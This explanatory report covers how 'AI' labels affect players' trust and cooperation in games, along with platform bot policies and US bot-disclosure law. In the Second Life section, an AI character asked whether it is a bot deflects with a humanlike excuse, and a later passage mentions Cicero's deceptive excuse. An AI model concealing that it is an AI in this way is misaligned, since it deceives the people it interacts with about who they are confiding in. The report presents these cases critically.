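Reactions to a labelled bot depend on both the label and how the bot then behaves. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the label by using only human players. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, and players did not know how they themselves were labelled. Any two players could close a deal by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds, which could leave the third with nothing.

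In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned an average of 72.5p a round and players with the Human label 87.9p, a gap of about 18%. Exclusion from agreements explains only a small part of this gap. The "AI" players joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the "humans", but when they did join they received about 87p, while the "humans" received almost £1. If the "AI" players had joined as often as the "humans" but still received 87p each time, they would have earned about 77p a round, closing only about 4p of the gap. The difference in treatment began with the first offers, when a "human" facing one opponent of each kind offered the other "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4.

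The gap stayed about the same over ten rounds with the same partners, even though the supposed AIs were actually people and bargained like people. It also hardly changed when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human. The experiment doesn't show whether players thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less.

For a game studio, this matters mainly because labels can be wrong. If bot-detection software mistakes a human for an AI, that player could get worse trades and fewer useful alliances without learning why. In *Who is AI?* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), 84 pairs of people played an investment game in which the instructions cast each player as either a human or an AI. People returned less money to investors they took for AI. Investors cast as AI also sent less than usual, while recipients cast as AI returned more. In a real game, a player who knew about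 a mistaken label might adapt in similar ways.

### Knowing only that AI may be present

Players of PUBG and Fortnite are told at most that some opponents may be bots. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation with 2,905 people and five one-off games, including the version of the prisoner's dilemma described above. In each game, ChatGPT could make the partner's choice, and the partner still received the money. Some participants gave separate answers for when the partner chose in person and when ChatGPT did. Others knew only that the partner might have secretly let ChatGPT choose.

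The participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding treated it worse:

| Behaviour | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a safer game, the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Gave the most common answer when both had to match | 69% | 60% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated, so a player who defected against it would have collected 8 points instead of 5. Defecting hurt the person ChatGPT was playing for. In the matching game, the extra unpredictability hurt both sides.

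Uncertainty about whether a partner had delegated to ChatGPT had no such effect. The researchers combined all the choices into an index of how they affected payoffs. The index was 0.71 towards partners who had openly decided for themselves, 0.63 towards partners who had openly delegated, and 0.71 when people couldn't tell. About 41% of choices in that last condition were in fact delegated, so the index would have been about 0.68 if people had adjusted for the share of delegated choices. They seem to have treated all of these partners as if they had decided for themselves, even though they said afterwards that they expected others to delegate.

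The two conditions differed in more than the label. Participants who knew who was deciding answered for both kinds of partner, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two, while the others answered only once. The label's effect might be smaller if each person saw only one kind. Participants also got no feedback between games, so they had no chance to revise their views.

If the result holds in games, studios have little reason to worry that a general notice will make players hostile or suspicious. But the notice may also do little for players, who could know that 12 of 19 opponents are bots and still treat each one as a person.

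The experiment is also relevant to user-run agents. People delegated slightly more often when they could hide it, 41% of the time compared with 38%. A separate group of 647 raters mostly did no better than chance at identifying ChatGPT's decisions until they also saw written reasons for them. In a game without chat, an accurate label may therefore be the only sign that a user is letting an AI play for them.

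### Learning which partners are reliable

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people that let participants compare humans and bots over time, which neither of the other experiments with bots did. These studies are the best evidence so far on what a label does in a small community.

The mixed communities had 15 members: five human "selectors" and ten "candidates", five of them human and five bots. The bots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no instructions on strategy. Each round, a selector received 10 points and met two candidates at random. The selector could send both candidates the same question, and each wrote a reply that all three could read. The selector then invested the 10 points in one candidate or kept them. Without knowing the selector's decision, each candidate decided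 how much to return if chosen. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate sent back the amount they had decided on. At the end of the round, all three saw the selector's choice and both candidates' return decisions.

Suppose a selector asks two candidates how much of 30 points each will give back. Candidate A, a bot, promises 19 in two friendly sentences and has decided to return 19. Candidate B, a human, writes "half" but has decided to return 11, breaking the promise as human candidates often did. These returns are close to the averages in the first study. If the selector picks A, the selector ends the round with 19 points and A keeps 11. If the selector picks B, the selector ends with 11 and B keeps 19. If the selector trusts neither, the selector has 10 and the candidates get nothing.

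In Study 1, the bots did not disclose that they were bots. They returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the humans, so investing in a bot earned about 9 points and investing in a human earned little more than 1. The bots' messages were also longer, averaging 120 characters compared with 48 for the humans. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked the most profitable candidate in about 76% of rounds.

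Selectors did not discover this rule. They chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The bots made the community more generous, but they also made it harder for selectors to choose well. Selectors made the best available choice 57% of the time, compared with 68% in all-human groups.

The selectors' guesses suggest why. They expected 13.7 points from the bots and 12.8 from the humans, far too little from one and slightly too much from the other. Jiang and colleagues explained this with a standard model of learning, in which a person corrects a belief by some fraction α of the latest surprise:

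new belief = old belief + α × (actual return − old belief)

Suppose a selector expects 12 points from any candidate and has an α of 0.2 (invented figures). An unlabelled bot returns 19. If the selector takes it for a human, the selector's estimate for humans rises to 12 + 0.2 × 7, or 13.4, and the estimate for bots stays at 12. The selector may then take a disappointing human for a bot and lower the estimate for bots. The researchers call this misattribution. Misattribution can't be the whole explanation, because a selector who only confused humans with bots should end up expecting about 15 points from both. The actual guesses were lower, so selectors were probably also slow to believe that anyone would be so generous.

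For Study 2, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots. In half of the groups they added nothing more, which made this a general notice. In the other half, an icon marked each candidate as human or bot. The general notice alone changed little, and selectors still chose both kinds about equally often. The icons had two opposite effects, one after the other:

| Condition | Chose a human | Chose a bot |
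|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no labels, whole game | 45% | 41% |
| Study 2: labels, first two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Study 2: labels, second half | 39% | 54% |
| Study 3: no labels, second half | 41% | 50% |

At first, bots received many fewer investments when they were labeled. Selectors apparently just preferred a person, since even in the first two rounds they expected at least as much money from bots as from humans. But the label also let them see which returns came from bots and which from humans, and by the second half of the game they chose bots more often. They also learned to believe the bots' promises and to discount the humans'.

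Both shifts in Study 2 were only just statistically significant. Study 3 extended the game from 10 rounds to 18 and found the same pattern, which makes it more convincing. With the extra rounds, selectors in the unlabelled groups also eventually came to choose bots more often. Their beliefs remained less accurate than those of selectors in the labelled groups, however, and some stopped investing. Even late in the game, though, selectors in the unlabelled groups withheld their points in only about 9% of rounds (see table).

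Once selectors had learned from the labels, they chose human candidates less often. In Study 2 the humans kept up their earnings by returning less to each selector who still chose them. In the longer Study 3 their earnings fell in the second half. They could have competed by returning more, but selectors judged humans as a group, so one generous person would mostly have improved the reputation of the other four. Similarly, a guild leader who can see that the AI recruits always turn up and share might stop inviting human players.

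Ten rounds reversed the bias against bots in Jiang's experiment, but 50 rounds did not remove it in Ishowo-Oloko's 2019 experiment. One likely reason is that Jiang's selectors saw humans and bots side by side, whereas each of Ishowo-Oloko's participants had only one partner. The choices also differed. Selectors could pick the more reliable bots out of self-interest, without any goodwill towards machines, but cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma means giving up a quick gain at the partner's expense. People can evidently use labels to learn which partners are useful without becoming any kinder to them.

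Jiang and colleagues' bots were unusually helpful, and they ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Five other leading models behaved similarly under the same instructions, but a company could easily instruct its bots to be less generous or to write shorter messages. People would probably discover the lower generosity if the bots were labeled. Shorter messages would remove the best clue for identifying unlabeled bots.

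### When no one can single out the AI

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no such penalty. They used a public goods game with groups of three humans and one bot. Each round, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four.

If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 400 tokens grows to 600 and each member gets 150. If one member keeps all 100 tokens, the other three put in 300, which grows to 450, and each of the four gets 112.5. The member who gave nothing then has 212.5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, individuals earn more by acting selfishly, but the group earns less in total.

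Some groups saw the bot labelled as a human and others saw it labelled as an AI. Across 236 people and ten rounds, the label made no significant difference to contributions. The estimated gap was about half a token out of 100, and the researchers calculated that any real effect was probably smaller than 5 tokens. That limit may be a little too low, because they treated participants as independent although they played in groups of three. Even so, the experiment would very likely have detected a penalty like the one in the bargaining experiment.

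Participants saw only the group's total and their own payoff after each round, and they could not talk. The bot's behaviour made no clear difference either. In some groups it always contributed everything, in others it matched the average, and in others it never contributed. People who could not react to a partner that contributed nothing for ten rounds could hardly have reacted to its label. They also could not punish the AI alone, because holding back tokens lowered the two other humans' payoffs as well.

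Mutzner and colleagues suggest the human majority as another possible explanation, because earlier research had found a penalty when people believed that all their partners were machines. The later bargaining experiment, by two of the same researchers, counts against this, because its payoff gap was almost twice as large in groups with a human majority (22p a round, compared with 12p). Whether people can aim a decision at a particular player seems to matter more than who is in the majority.

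Both situations occur in games. A clan that shows its members only the total in a shared treasury resembles the public goods game, and an AI label might have little effect there. A squad shooter usually shows who did the damage and who revived whom, so players can judge an AI teammate individually, as Jiang's selectors could, and withhold help from that teammate alone.

### Advice, help and closeness

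An AI label does not push every kind of trust in the same direction. In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023), a Carnegie Mellon study, people solved chess puzzles and designed trusses (load-bearing frameworks of bars) with an AI teammate. Some were told truthfully that the teammate was an AI, and others were told it was human. People accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. The label did not affect the pair's performance, which depended on how good the teammate was.

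The choice of tasks probably explains this result, since most people know that computers are good at chess. A player might follow a labelled AI's advice on where to land in PUBG but be less willing to share ammunition with it. The study weakens one argument for hiding that a teammate is an AI, which is that people would otherwise ignore its good advice.

People may also help an AI more when it is labeled as one. In an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, each team member looked after one segment of a task but could step in when a teammate fell short. The participants' teammates were all software and behaved identically. *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that people put about a third less effort into making up for teammates with human-like cues than for those with an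 AI label, both under fixed pay and when teams competed.

Getu and colleagues suggest that people get less satisfaction from helping a teammate who seems human. People may also hesitate to take over a human's job because it could look like criticism, but not mind correcting a machine. If so, players in a game might rescue labelled AI teammates more often, and might also end up doing more of the work themselves.

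A label also changes how people compete. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of an experiment with a guessing game in which perfectly logical players would all choose zero. People chose numbers closer to zero when their opponents were language models, and those who were good at strategic reasoning shifted most. Players who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. This gives some support to DeepMind's worry that people would not have played normally against an announced AlphaStar, although the players in this experiment changed their play out of respect for the AI.

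The label does the most harm when people want companionship. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in a text version of a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly. Their partners' answers had been written in advance by either humans or a language model. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the model's answers made participants feel closer to their partners than the humans' answers did, but only when participants believed a human had written them.

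This is a better reason to label conversational characters in social virtual worlds than to leave them unlabelled, although the companies that run those worlds could see a commercial advantage in leaving the label off. If people feel less close to a partner once they know it is an AI, they care whether the partner is human, and a company that hides this gains their closeness by withholding something they would want to know. Someone who unknowingly cooperates with a bot in the prisoner's dilemma at least gets the benefits of cooperation, but someone who confides in a supposed friend for months may feel, on learning it is an AI, that the friendship never existed.

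### Simulated StarCraft players

An experiment in a real competitive game would be more relevant than any of these. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) studied AI disclosure in StarCraft II in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, but most of their results come from simulated players. They used Google's Gemini model to generate "personas", such as a cautious novice or an expert with fast hands, and had these personas rate an opponent's fairness, toxicity and trustworthiness. The statistics therefore describe what Gemini produced when given these characters, and agreement among 40 personas can't be treated as agreement among 40 people.

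Chua and colleagues also had 32 real people play, but split across three conditions and three skill levels, that left only three or four people in each group, too few to settle anything. The players' answers still cast doubt on the personas' answers. The personas generally preferred disclosure, whereas real players at every skill level rated a superhuman AI as fairer when they hadn't been told about it. Novices gave it an average fairness rating of 3.5 out of 5 without disclosure and 2.2 with it. Yet novices and experts trusted the AI more when told about it, while intermediate players trusted it less.

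Even a larger version of this experiment would not isolate the effect of an AI label. The experiment disclosed that the opponent had superhuman abilities, and in that condition the AI's chat messages to the personas also mentioned its superior speed. Players who would accept an opponent labeled "AI" might still resent it for boasting about its abilities.

### From ten rounds to a lasting world

The early bias against labelled partners is the finding most likely to carry over to long-lived virtual worlds, since it appears in several different games. A studio that adds labelled AI teammates can expect players to avoid them at first, but avoidance in the first week wouldn't show that labels have failed. Whether the bias fades probably depends on whether players can see what each teammate contributes and compare AI teammates with human ones. It also depends on whether the AI is a good teammate.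 If a labelled bot deserts its squad, players will learn with good reason to avoid bots.

Misattribution is likely to matter in these worlds too. Newcomers to a town full of unlabelled AI residents who are tireless and generous may come to expect the same of humans, which would make them easy to swindle. The bots in PUBG's normal matches could cause the opposite mistake, since people who take them for humans will underestimate other players' skill.

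Reputation could partly substitute for a label. Jiang's selectors met anonymous candidates, so they could learn mainly from the icon. In a world where names last for years, players can remember that a particular neighbour always repays loans, whether or not they know that the neighbour is software. Reputation is less useful if the company can replace the model behind a name overnight. Players wouldn't learn of the replacement from a label alone either, but they would know from the label that one was possible.

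The experiments are least informative about why people play at all. Most participants were paid, and a generous bot is an attractive partner for someone whose pay depends on the results. People who join a virtual world for company may care much more about having a human there. Of the laboratory studies, Kleinert's conversations come closest to that situation.

Field research has done little so far to fill the gap. The study of PUBG did not include labelled bots. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) studied the subject on Reddit, a discussion site where members don't share matches or a virtual place. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used online groups closer to the size of a game lobby. Each group had 20 places, 5, 10 or 15 of which were held by language-model agents, and played a traffic game for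 40 rounds. The human players knew that some of the others were AI but not how many or which. All the mixed groups received the same notice, so comparing them can't measure its effect.

A company that runs several copies of the same world could learn more by labelling the AI players on a random selection of its servers. Over several months, it could record whom people on the labelled and unlabelled servers trade with, invite back and leave behind. It would have to label all or none of the AI players on each server, because players share what they know about bots. It could still give everyone a general notice beforehand, which would probably not spoil the comparison, judging by Dvorak's and Jiang's results.

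## Platform rules for bot accounts and AI characters

Some platforms already label AI players, so their rules give some idea of how labels work outside the laboratory. The rules differ on whether AI players are allowed, who must declare them, who can see the declaration, and what happens if an AI player is not declared.

### Second Life

Second Life is an online world, opened in 2003, where people build houses, run shops and talk through avatars. Its operator, Linden Lab, permits bots that have a legitimate use. The company's *Scripted Agent Policy* calls them "scripted agents" and defines them as any script or program that "automates access to Second Life" through the interfaces built for its viewer, the program residents use to enter the world. This definition covers bots controlled by language models as well as those that follow hand-written rules. Anyone who owns an account "primarily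 operating as a Scripted Agent" must declare it on a settings page.

The policy's stated reason for this duty is to make account statistics and search results more accurate. Each plot of land has a traffic score, the total minutes that visitors spent there the day before. Ten bots standing in an empty shop around the clock would add 14,400 minutes to its score, which the policy forbids. The policy also limits each owner's bots to a combined 5,000 messages a day. These rules protect search results and the servers but do little for residents who mistake a bot for a person.

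Linden Lab introduced a way to declare Second Life accounts as bots in 2009. Nino (2009), in *Second Life users can flag accounts as bots, to no effect*, reported that the declaration's purpose was unknown and compared it to asking law-abiding gun owners to leave their names at the police station. The declaration became useful to landowners in March 2023, after residents complained about BonnieBots, whose bots gathered data across Second Life. Linden Lab's *New Feature* announced deny_bots, a setting that keeps declared bots out of an estate (one or more regions under the same management). modemworld.me's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023) explains that the setting covers the whole estate, so someone with a single plot there can't use it. Bots on the estate's access list, or with manager's rights, can still enter.

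Second Life residents need a script to check whether a neighbour is a bot. Declaring an account as a bot sets a marker that scripts can read, and Second Life Wiki's *AGENT AUTOMATED* provides an example script that residents can wear and touch to list the declared bots around them. If the script finds none, it displays "only other humans", which is a mistake because it has only checked that nobody nearby carries the marker.

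Bumping Pixels proposed fuller disclosure in *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*. A bot's profile would read "scripted agent" instead of "resident", link to the person responsible for the bot, and state its purpose, such as "Region moderation". Another resident replied by asking for clear identification of "ANY of these things that could be mistaken for a human".

Enforcement relies heavily on residents, who can report an undeclared bot under the category "Disturbing the Peace". Linden Lab then investigates and may suspend or close the account. It can also mark an account as a bot itself, and sometimes does so wrongly. According to the Second Life Wiki, some old accounts from a promotion are marked by accident, so their human owners are treated as bots when a landowner switches on deny_bots.

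Blocking declared bots also gives owners a reason not to declare them. Linden Lab bans bots from Linden Homes, its residential estate, but the block lapsed for a time in September 2025. Lou Netizen reported in *Estate setting "deny_bots" disabled for Belliseria/"Linden Homes 2"* that declared bots then appeared on the estate, where previously the only bots had been undeclared. These are one resident's observations, but they fit the way the setting works, since it blocks only declared bots and an undeclared bot keeps its access unless someone notices it.

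Linden Lab itself seems to have ignored the rule. In *Scripted Agents*, a page on the company's Second Life feedback site, a resident complains about the AI characters at Castaway Cove, an official attraction. One was called Greeter Bot, but others had names like "xXFireEmberXx" and no bot marker. The resident became suspicious because several accounts were about the same age, and asked one whether it was a bot. It replied that it was speaking with someone else and would "be happy to talk to you in a bit". The character did not disclose that it was a bot when asked, and its excuse made it seem more human. Meanwhile, a stranger asked whether the resident was a bot.

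Linden Lab launched a tool for designing AI characters in December 2024, using technology from the company Convai. modemworld.me's *LL announce a pause in the current SL AI character designer project* reports that Linden Lab soon suspended the project because of residents' feedback, relaunched it, and then announced on July 31, 2025 that the company would pause or close the project in September.

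The experience left residents divided over whether one marker is enough. Send Starlight, in *Add option in estate settings for allowing ConvAI bots*, wanted landowners to be able to admit conversational characters while excluding other bots. Peter Stindberg, a resident who describes himself as a bot researcher, called for the "same rules for all bots" and recalled the backlash when the company "forgot" to label its Convai characters. Send Starlight then suggested that owners declare what each bot does, such as track people or hold conversations, but conceded that owners could lie.

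### VRChat and Horizon Worlds

VRChat is another social world, popular with owners of virtual reality headsets. Its *Creator Guidelines* (updated April 15, 2025) let people write programs that communicate with its servers. Each program must send its name, version and contact details with its requests, and VRChat will take action against programs that "misrepresent" or omit them. This identifies the operator, as Bumping Pixels called for in Second Life, but only to VRChat. The guidelines do not require programs to show a label to other users.

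VRChat requires creators to label worlds and avatars that contain, for example, graphic violence or extreme horror, and users can filter them out. Adding an "AI" category to this system would not quite work, because it would label the avatar rather than whoever is controlling it, and a human and a bot could use the same avatar.

World creators in VRChat also have less power than landowners in Second Life. Creators may act against someone who misbehaves, but VRChat's guidelines forbid them to use a "block list" to moderate people in advance, so they apparently could not program a world to turn away known bots.

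In Meta's Horizon Worlds, both Meta's language models and creators' own bots can appear among the visitors. The help page on AI characters explains that people can talk to them "as you would any other player" and that they "may appear similar to other characters". This notice is general and reaches only people who find the page. According to the page, Meta processes what people say to these characters, including anything said to one by accident and any background noise. To avoid this, a person needs to know which character is an AI before speaking near it.

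*Artificial Traffic (Bots) Policy Reminder*, by MisterOsiris, asks creators who run bots to add the bot accounts to their worlds "as editors". Creators who don't comply may lose their standing in Meta's creator program and their ability to earn money. As with Second Life's traffic rule, the main concern seems to be inflated visitor numbers. Meta learns which accounts are bots, but the reminder does not ask creators to tell visitors.

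A platform could also put a notice about AI players in its terms of service. VRChat Wiki's *Legal & Guidelines* dates VRChat's terms to February 9, 2026 and says that they bind even users who don't read them. Roblox, a platform where people build and play each other's games, announced on its developer forum that its updated terms would take effect on April 30, 2026 (Roblox, 2026). Nearly everyone accepts such terms without reading them, so almost no one would see the notice they had formally accepted.

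### Marked accounts on Lichess

Lichess, a free chess website, has a much more visible system. Chess engines (programs that calculate moves) play far better than any human, so using one secretly ruins a game. The site's rules, as reproduced by API Evangelist, a directory of programming interfaces, forbid engine play on normal accounts and allow it on bot accounts.

Lichess marks bot accounts with a BOT tag and lists them publicly so people can find one to challenge. Its announcement *Welcome Lichess Bots* excludes bots from "tournaments", "leaderboards" and "trophies" because the winner would be whoever had the most powerful computer. According to technical documentation hosted by Mintlify, a new bot account also leaves any tournaments it has entered and cannot join new teams.

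The rhythm game osu! also uses a BOT tag, mainly for programs that provide services in chat. osu!'s *Bot account* explains that owners have to apply for one, and that registering a bot as an ordinary player breaks the rule against having several accounts. Approved bots can send more messages than people can.

| Platform | May AI players take part? | Who declares them? | Who can see the declaration? | What if it is missing? |
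|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Life | Yes, with limits | The account's owner | Anyone using a suitable script | Possible suspension or closure |
| VRChat | Programs may connect, under conditions | The program's developer | VRChat | Moderation |
| Horizon Worlds (creators' bots) | Yes | The world's creator | Meta | Possible loss of status and income |
| Lichess | Yes, outside competitions | The account's owner | Everyone | Engine play counts as cheating |
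| osu! | Yes, after an application | The applicant | Everyone, on the website | The account breaks the rules |

Lichess lets declared bots use an engine, and osu! gives them a higher message limit. Second Life mostly restricts them. A platform that wants honest declarations could offer benefits too, such as useful functions reserved for declared bots.

### Agents that players bring themselves

Many games ban user-run agents altogether. The *GAME RULES* of Idle-Pixel, a small online game about slowly building up an account, warn players that a script "removes the accomplishement" of progress. The rules describe scripts as "trivial" to detect, but the game bans offenders in waves, so someone who runs a script for a week might not lose the account until the following month. Until then, other players see no label showing that they are competing with software.

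A platform that bans bots is in effect promising players that their opponents are human, and it can keep that promise only as well as it can detect bots. A ban also gives owners no reason to disclose their bots, because doing so means admitting to cheating. If the rules allow labelled bots, owners can at least run them honestly. Pokémon Showdown is moving in this direction with its planned register of bots. Lichess combines the two approaches, which is probably the best model for competitive games in which software is much stronger than people or never gets tired.

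Some owners do not think the rules apply to their agents. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) describes this problem on a chat network where bots need permission from a channel's operators before joining. People kept connecting agents built with the programs OpenClaw and Hermes, and several emailed the staff, apparently believing that the policy did not cover them. The same confusion is likely in games, since an owner may think of a "bot" as a crude script and an "agent" as something else. Second Life's definition avoids this by covering any program that automates access, whatever technology it uses.

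### What Steam's AI notice covers

Steam's disclosure rule covers developers' use of generative AI, not AI players as such. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) explain in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* that Valve, which owns Steam, has required developers to declare and describe this use since January 2024. Developers must also distinguish content they made beforehand from content that the game generates live.

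A game with AI-generated posters on its walls needs this notice even if every player is human, while scripted bots alone don't make it necessary because generative AI plays no part in how they choose their moves. Buyers may learn from the store page that a game with a conversational teammate uses live AI, but they won't learn during a match which squad member it is. Developers also can't declare agents that customers will later connect without permission.

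The same study compared negative reviews of 70 games with the notice and 19 without it. AI-related words appeared at a rate of 22.3% in the first group and 17.2% in the second, but given the uncertainty, the true difference could be zero. The word list included "lazy" and "soulless", which people also use about games made without AI, and the researchers did not control for the quality of the games. The study also concerned attitudes to AI-made content, which may differ from attitudes to an AI opponent.

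### A world whose owner knows

The World of Warcraft server with 1,800 bots is unusual because the only human on it is its creator, a Reddit user called Mr-Nilsson_85. *Esta versión de World of Warcraft no tiene humanos* (Miranda, 2026) describes how the creator connected the bots' chat to a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bots follow scripts to complete quests, practise professions and improve their equipment, and the language model supplies only their conversation. They discuss assigned topics and respond to each other and to the creator, and at times the chat sounds to the creator like hundreds of people.

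This deceives no one, since the owner can enjoy the illusion while knowing exactly how it works. It would be different if the owner invited guests without telling them. Little technical skill is needed to build such a place. Piwoński reports that the creator is not a programmer and had AI explain nearly every step. (Blizzard, the game's publisher, opposes private servers and has recently sued the operators of another one.)

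Suppose the owner invites one newcomer, who then shares the world with the owner and 1,800 bots. Telling the newcomer "Everyone here except Mr-Nilsson_85 is a bot" would identify every participant without 1,800 labels. If 20 more people joined, that sentence would no longer be true. Marking the 22 humans would then be simpler than marking the bots, as long as the owner kept the marks up to date.

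The newcomer would also need to know what the bots can do. Their chat has no connection to their play, so a bot may talk about an enemy but can't agree to help kill it, trade an item or organise a group. Without a warning, the newcomer could take this for rudeness. The owner should also explain that chat messages go to DeepSeek, and that the software requests paid replies from DeepSeek only while a human is connected. Otherwise, a newcomer who arrives during a lively conversation may think the bots also chat when no one is there to read it.

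Newcomers should learn all of this before they create a character. A busy-looking world might delight someone who wants to explore, but someone looking for friends could spend weeks there before discovering that they can't make any.

### Problems with labels

The resident who complained about Castaway Cove suggested putting the characters in a group whose members have "[NPC]" above their heads. That would be quick, but residents can create groups with their own titles, so a person could wear the same title to be left alone or to listen to conversations that others would not have in front of a human. A reliable mark has to be one that only the platform can assign, and it should appear outside the parts of a name or avatar that users can edit. Lichess controls its BOT title this way. In the Lichess forum thread *How got the title "BOT"*, a player who asks how to get the title learns that humans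 can't have it.

Even a genuine bot badge may leave players unsure who made the bot. A player on the Lichess forum had clicked on a BOT tag and learned that the account was a chess robot, but still wondered whether Lichess had made it. Outside developers make the bots, and a badge that linked to the operator's name would have answered the question.

Voice chat is harder to label because players may hear a voice from behind or over a team channel, where they can't see a badge above the avatar. Fortnite's Darth Vader had a famous voice, but most synthetic voices could be mistaken for another player's. The game could display the speaker's name and badge whenever an AI player talks, or have the character introduce itself as an AI. The character would have to repeat a spoken introduction for anyone who joined later. The European Commission has also recommended formats for notices.

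Labels can also help people exploit bots. In a rated game, repeatedly beating a weak bot should soon earn a player few points, because the bot's rating falls with each loss. But a player on the Lichess forum pointed out that this takes time, and that ratings there cannot fall below 600. Once a bot reaches that floor, people with very low ratings can keep taking points from it. The site could prevent this by not counting games against bots towards human ratings, though bot developers would lose a useful measure of strength. Bots can exploit people as well. A group of bot owners on Lichess excludes from its leaderboard any bot that "farms" weaker opponents or plays only against humans.

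Harassment is a similar risk. Troublemakers can use a label to find a participant they can abuse without hurting a person, but people nearby still hear the abuse. To protect bystanders, platforms could apply their ordinary chat rules to what people say to AI characters. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a human marked as a bot would receive the abuse too. Second Life's accidental markers show that such errors happen even on a platform that relies mainly on owners' declarations.

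The most awkward problem is an account that passes between human and AI control. Second Life's rule covers accounts that "primarily" operate as bots, so a person who plays for three hours a day and leaves an AI in charge for two may not have to declare anything. People who meet the avatar during those two hours would have no warning. The declaration is also easy to change. In Second Life's *AI character region Access*, a user says they could not bring an AI character's account into Linden Homes until they unticked the box declaring it a bot.

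Lichess does not let an account alternate between human and bot play. Smithery, which offers a tool for connecting AI assistants to the site, repeats Lichess's warning that converting an account to a bot is irreversible and possible only before its first game. This rule suits chess, where a human and an engine have no good reason to share an account. It would suit a virtual world less well, because a shopkeeper there might want an AI to serve customers overnight under the same name.

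The label could change whenever control of the account passes between a person and an AI. The user who had trouble entering Linden Homes suggested a separate "AI character" status that would apply whenever Linden Lab's own service was running the account. Linden Lab could switch this label on and off automatically, since it would know when its service was in control. For an agent running on a resident's own computer, Linden Lab would still depend on the owner to declare each change. Neither method handles shared control well, such as when a person steers the avatar while a language model writes its conversation. In that case, "AI chat" would be a more accurate label than "bot", and would let other people know that an AI is writing the replies before they confide in it.

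## State bot-disclosure laws in the United States

Second Life and Lichess set their own rules for bots and can change them at any time. Companies with players in the United States must also follow state laws, which legislators mostly wrote for other products. California has restricted some undeclared bots since 2019. In 2025 and 2026, California and other states added laws on companion chatbots, which are roughly AI systems that give humanlike replies and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

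### California's law on sales and votes

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), took effect on July 1, 2019. It defines a "bot" as an automated online account where none, or almost none, of the actions or posts are a person's (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019).

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as reproduced by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

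Suppose a studio offers a free shooting game, makes its money by selling costumes, and fills beginners' matches with silent bots that have realistic names. Shooting at someone presumably counts as interacting with them, and the names are some evidence of an intent to mislead. It is less clear whether each bot is an "online account." The apparent bots in Marvel Rivals had profiles and account levels, but a bot that the software creates for one match and then deletes may have no account.

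The deception must also aim at a sale or a vote, so hiding bots merely to cheer up beginners doesn't violate the rule. Hidden bots may raise costume sales by keeping beginners in the game, but that link is very indirect, and the rule doesn't specify how direct it must be. An internal memo recommending hidden bots as a way to raise costume sales could therefore be important evidence that the deception was aimed at sales.

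Even with such a memo, the studio could reply that a silent bot communicates no content that could be false. A prosecutor might argue that the bot's behaviour conveys the message "you have just beaten a person", but that argument seems weak. The law fits a talking bot much better. If a bot teammate says it bought a costume yesterday and loves it, the studio is deceiving the player about the purchase as well as about who is speaking. But if the bot truthfully says that the costume is half price, the player is wrong only about who is speaking, and the studio might avoid liability.

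Most research and hobby agents fall outside the law because nobody is using them to sell anything. Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend would not have broken it, even if the player had been in California, and neither would Jaxcalibur's climb up the Pokémon rankings. The law also exempts service providers of online platforms, so a game company is probably not liable under it for bots its players run.

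### The bill that would have widened the duty

In 2025, California Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed a much broader rule in the bill AB 410. The original version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), would have required every bot, whatever its purpose, to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully if asked, and avoid misleading anyone about its identity. In a shooter, a bot would have had to make this disclosure before firing at a player.

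The committee's amendments narrowed this. They required whoever used a bot to disclose it when the bot "first communicates with the person". They covered applications as well as accounts, which would have included the temporary bots described above, but only if the bot worked without human oversight and a reasonable person communicating with it could believe it was human. The amendments probably would not have applied to a bot that never communicated.

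According to the committee, limiting the bill to bots that people could mistake for humans would exempt "cartoon characters in video games". This makes sense for a computer-controlled shopkeeper, but in a multiplayer game a human may well be controlling the cartoon character. Everyone in Marvel Rivals looks like a superhero, so a character's appearance doesn't show who is controlling it. The amended text did not mention cartoons or games, and a court could have decided that the bill covered a bot chatting among human players.

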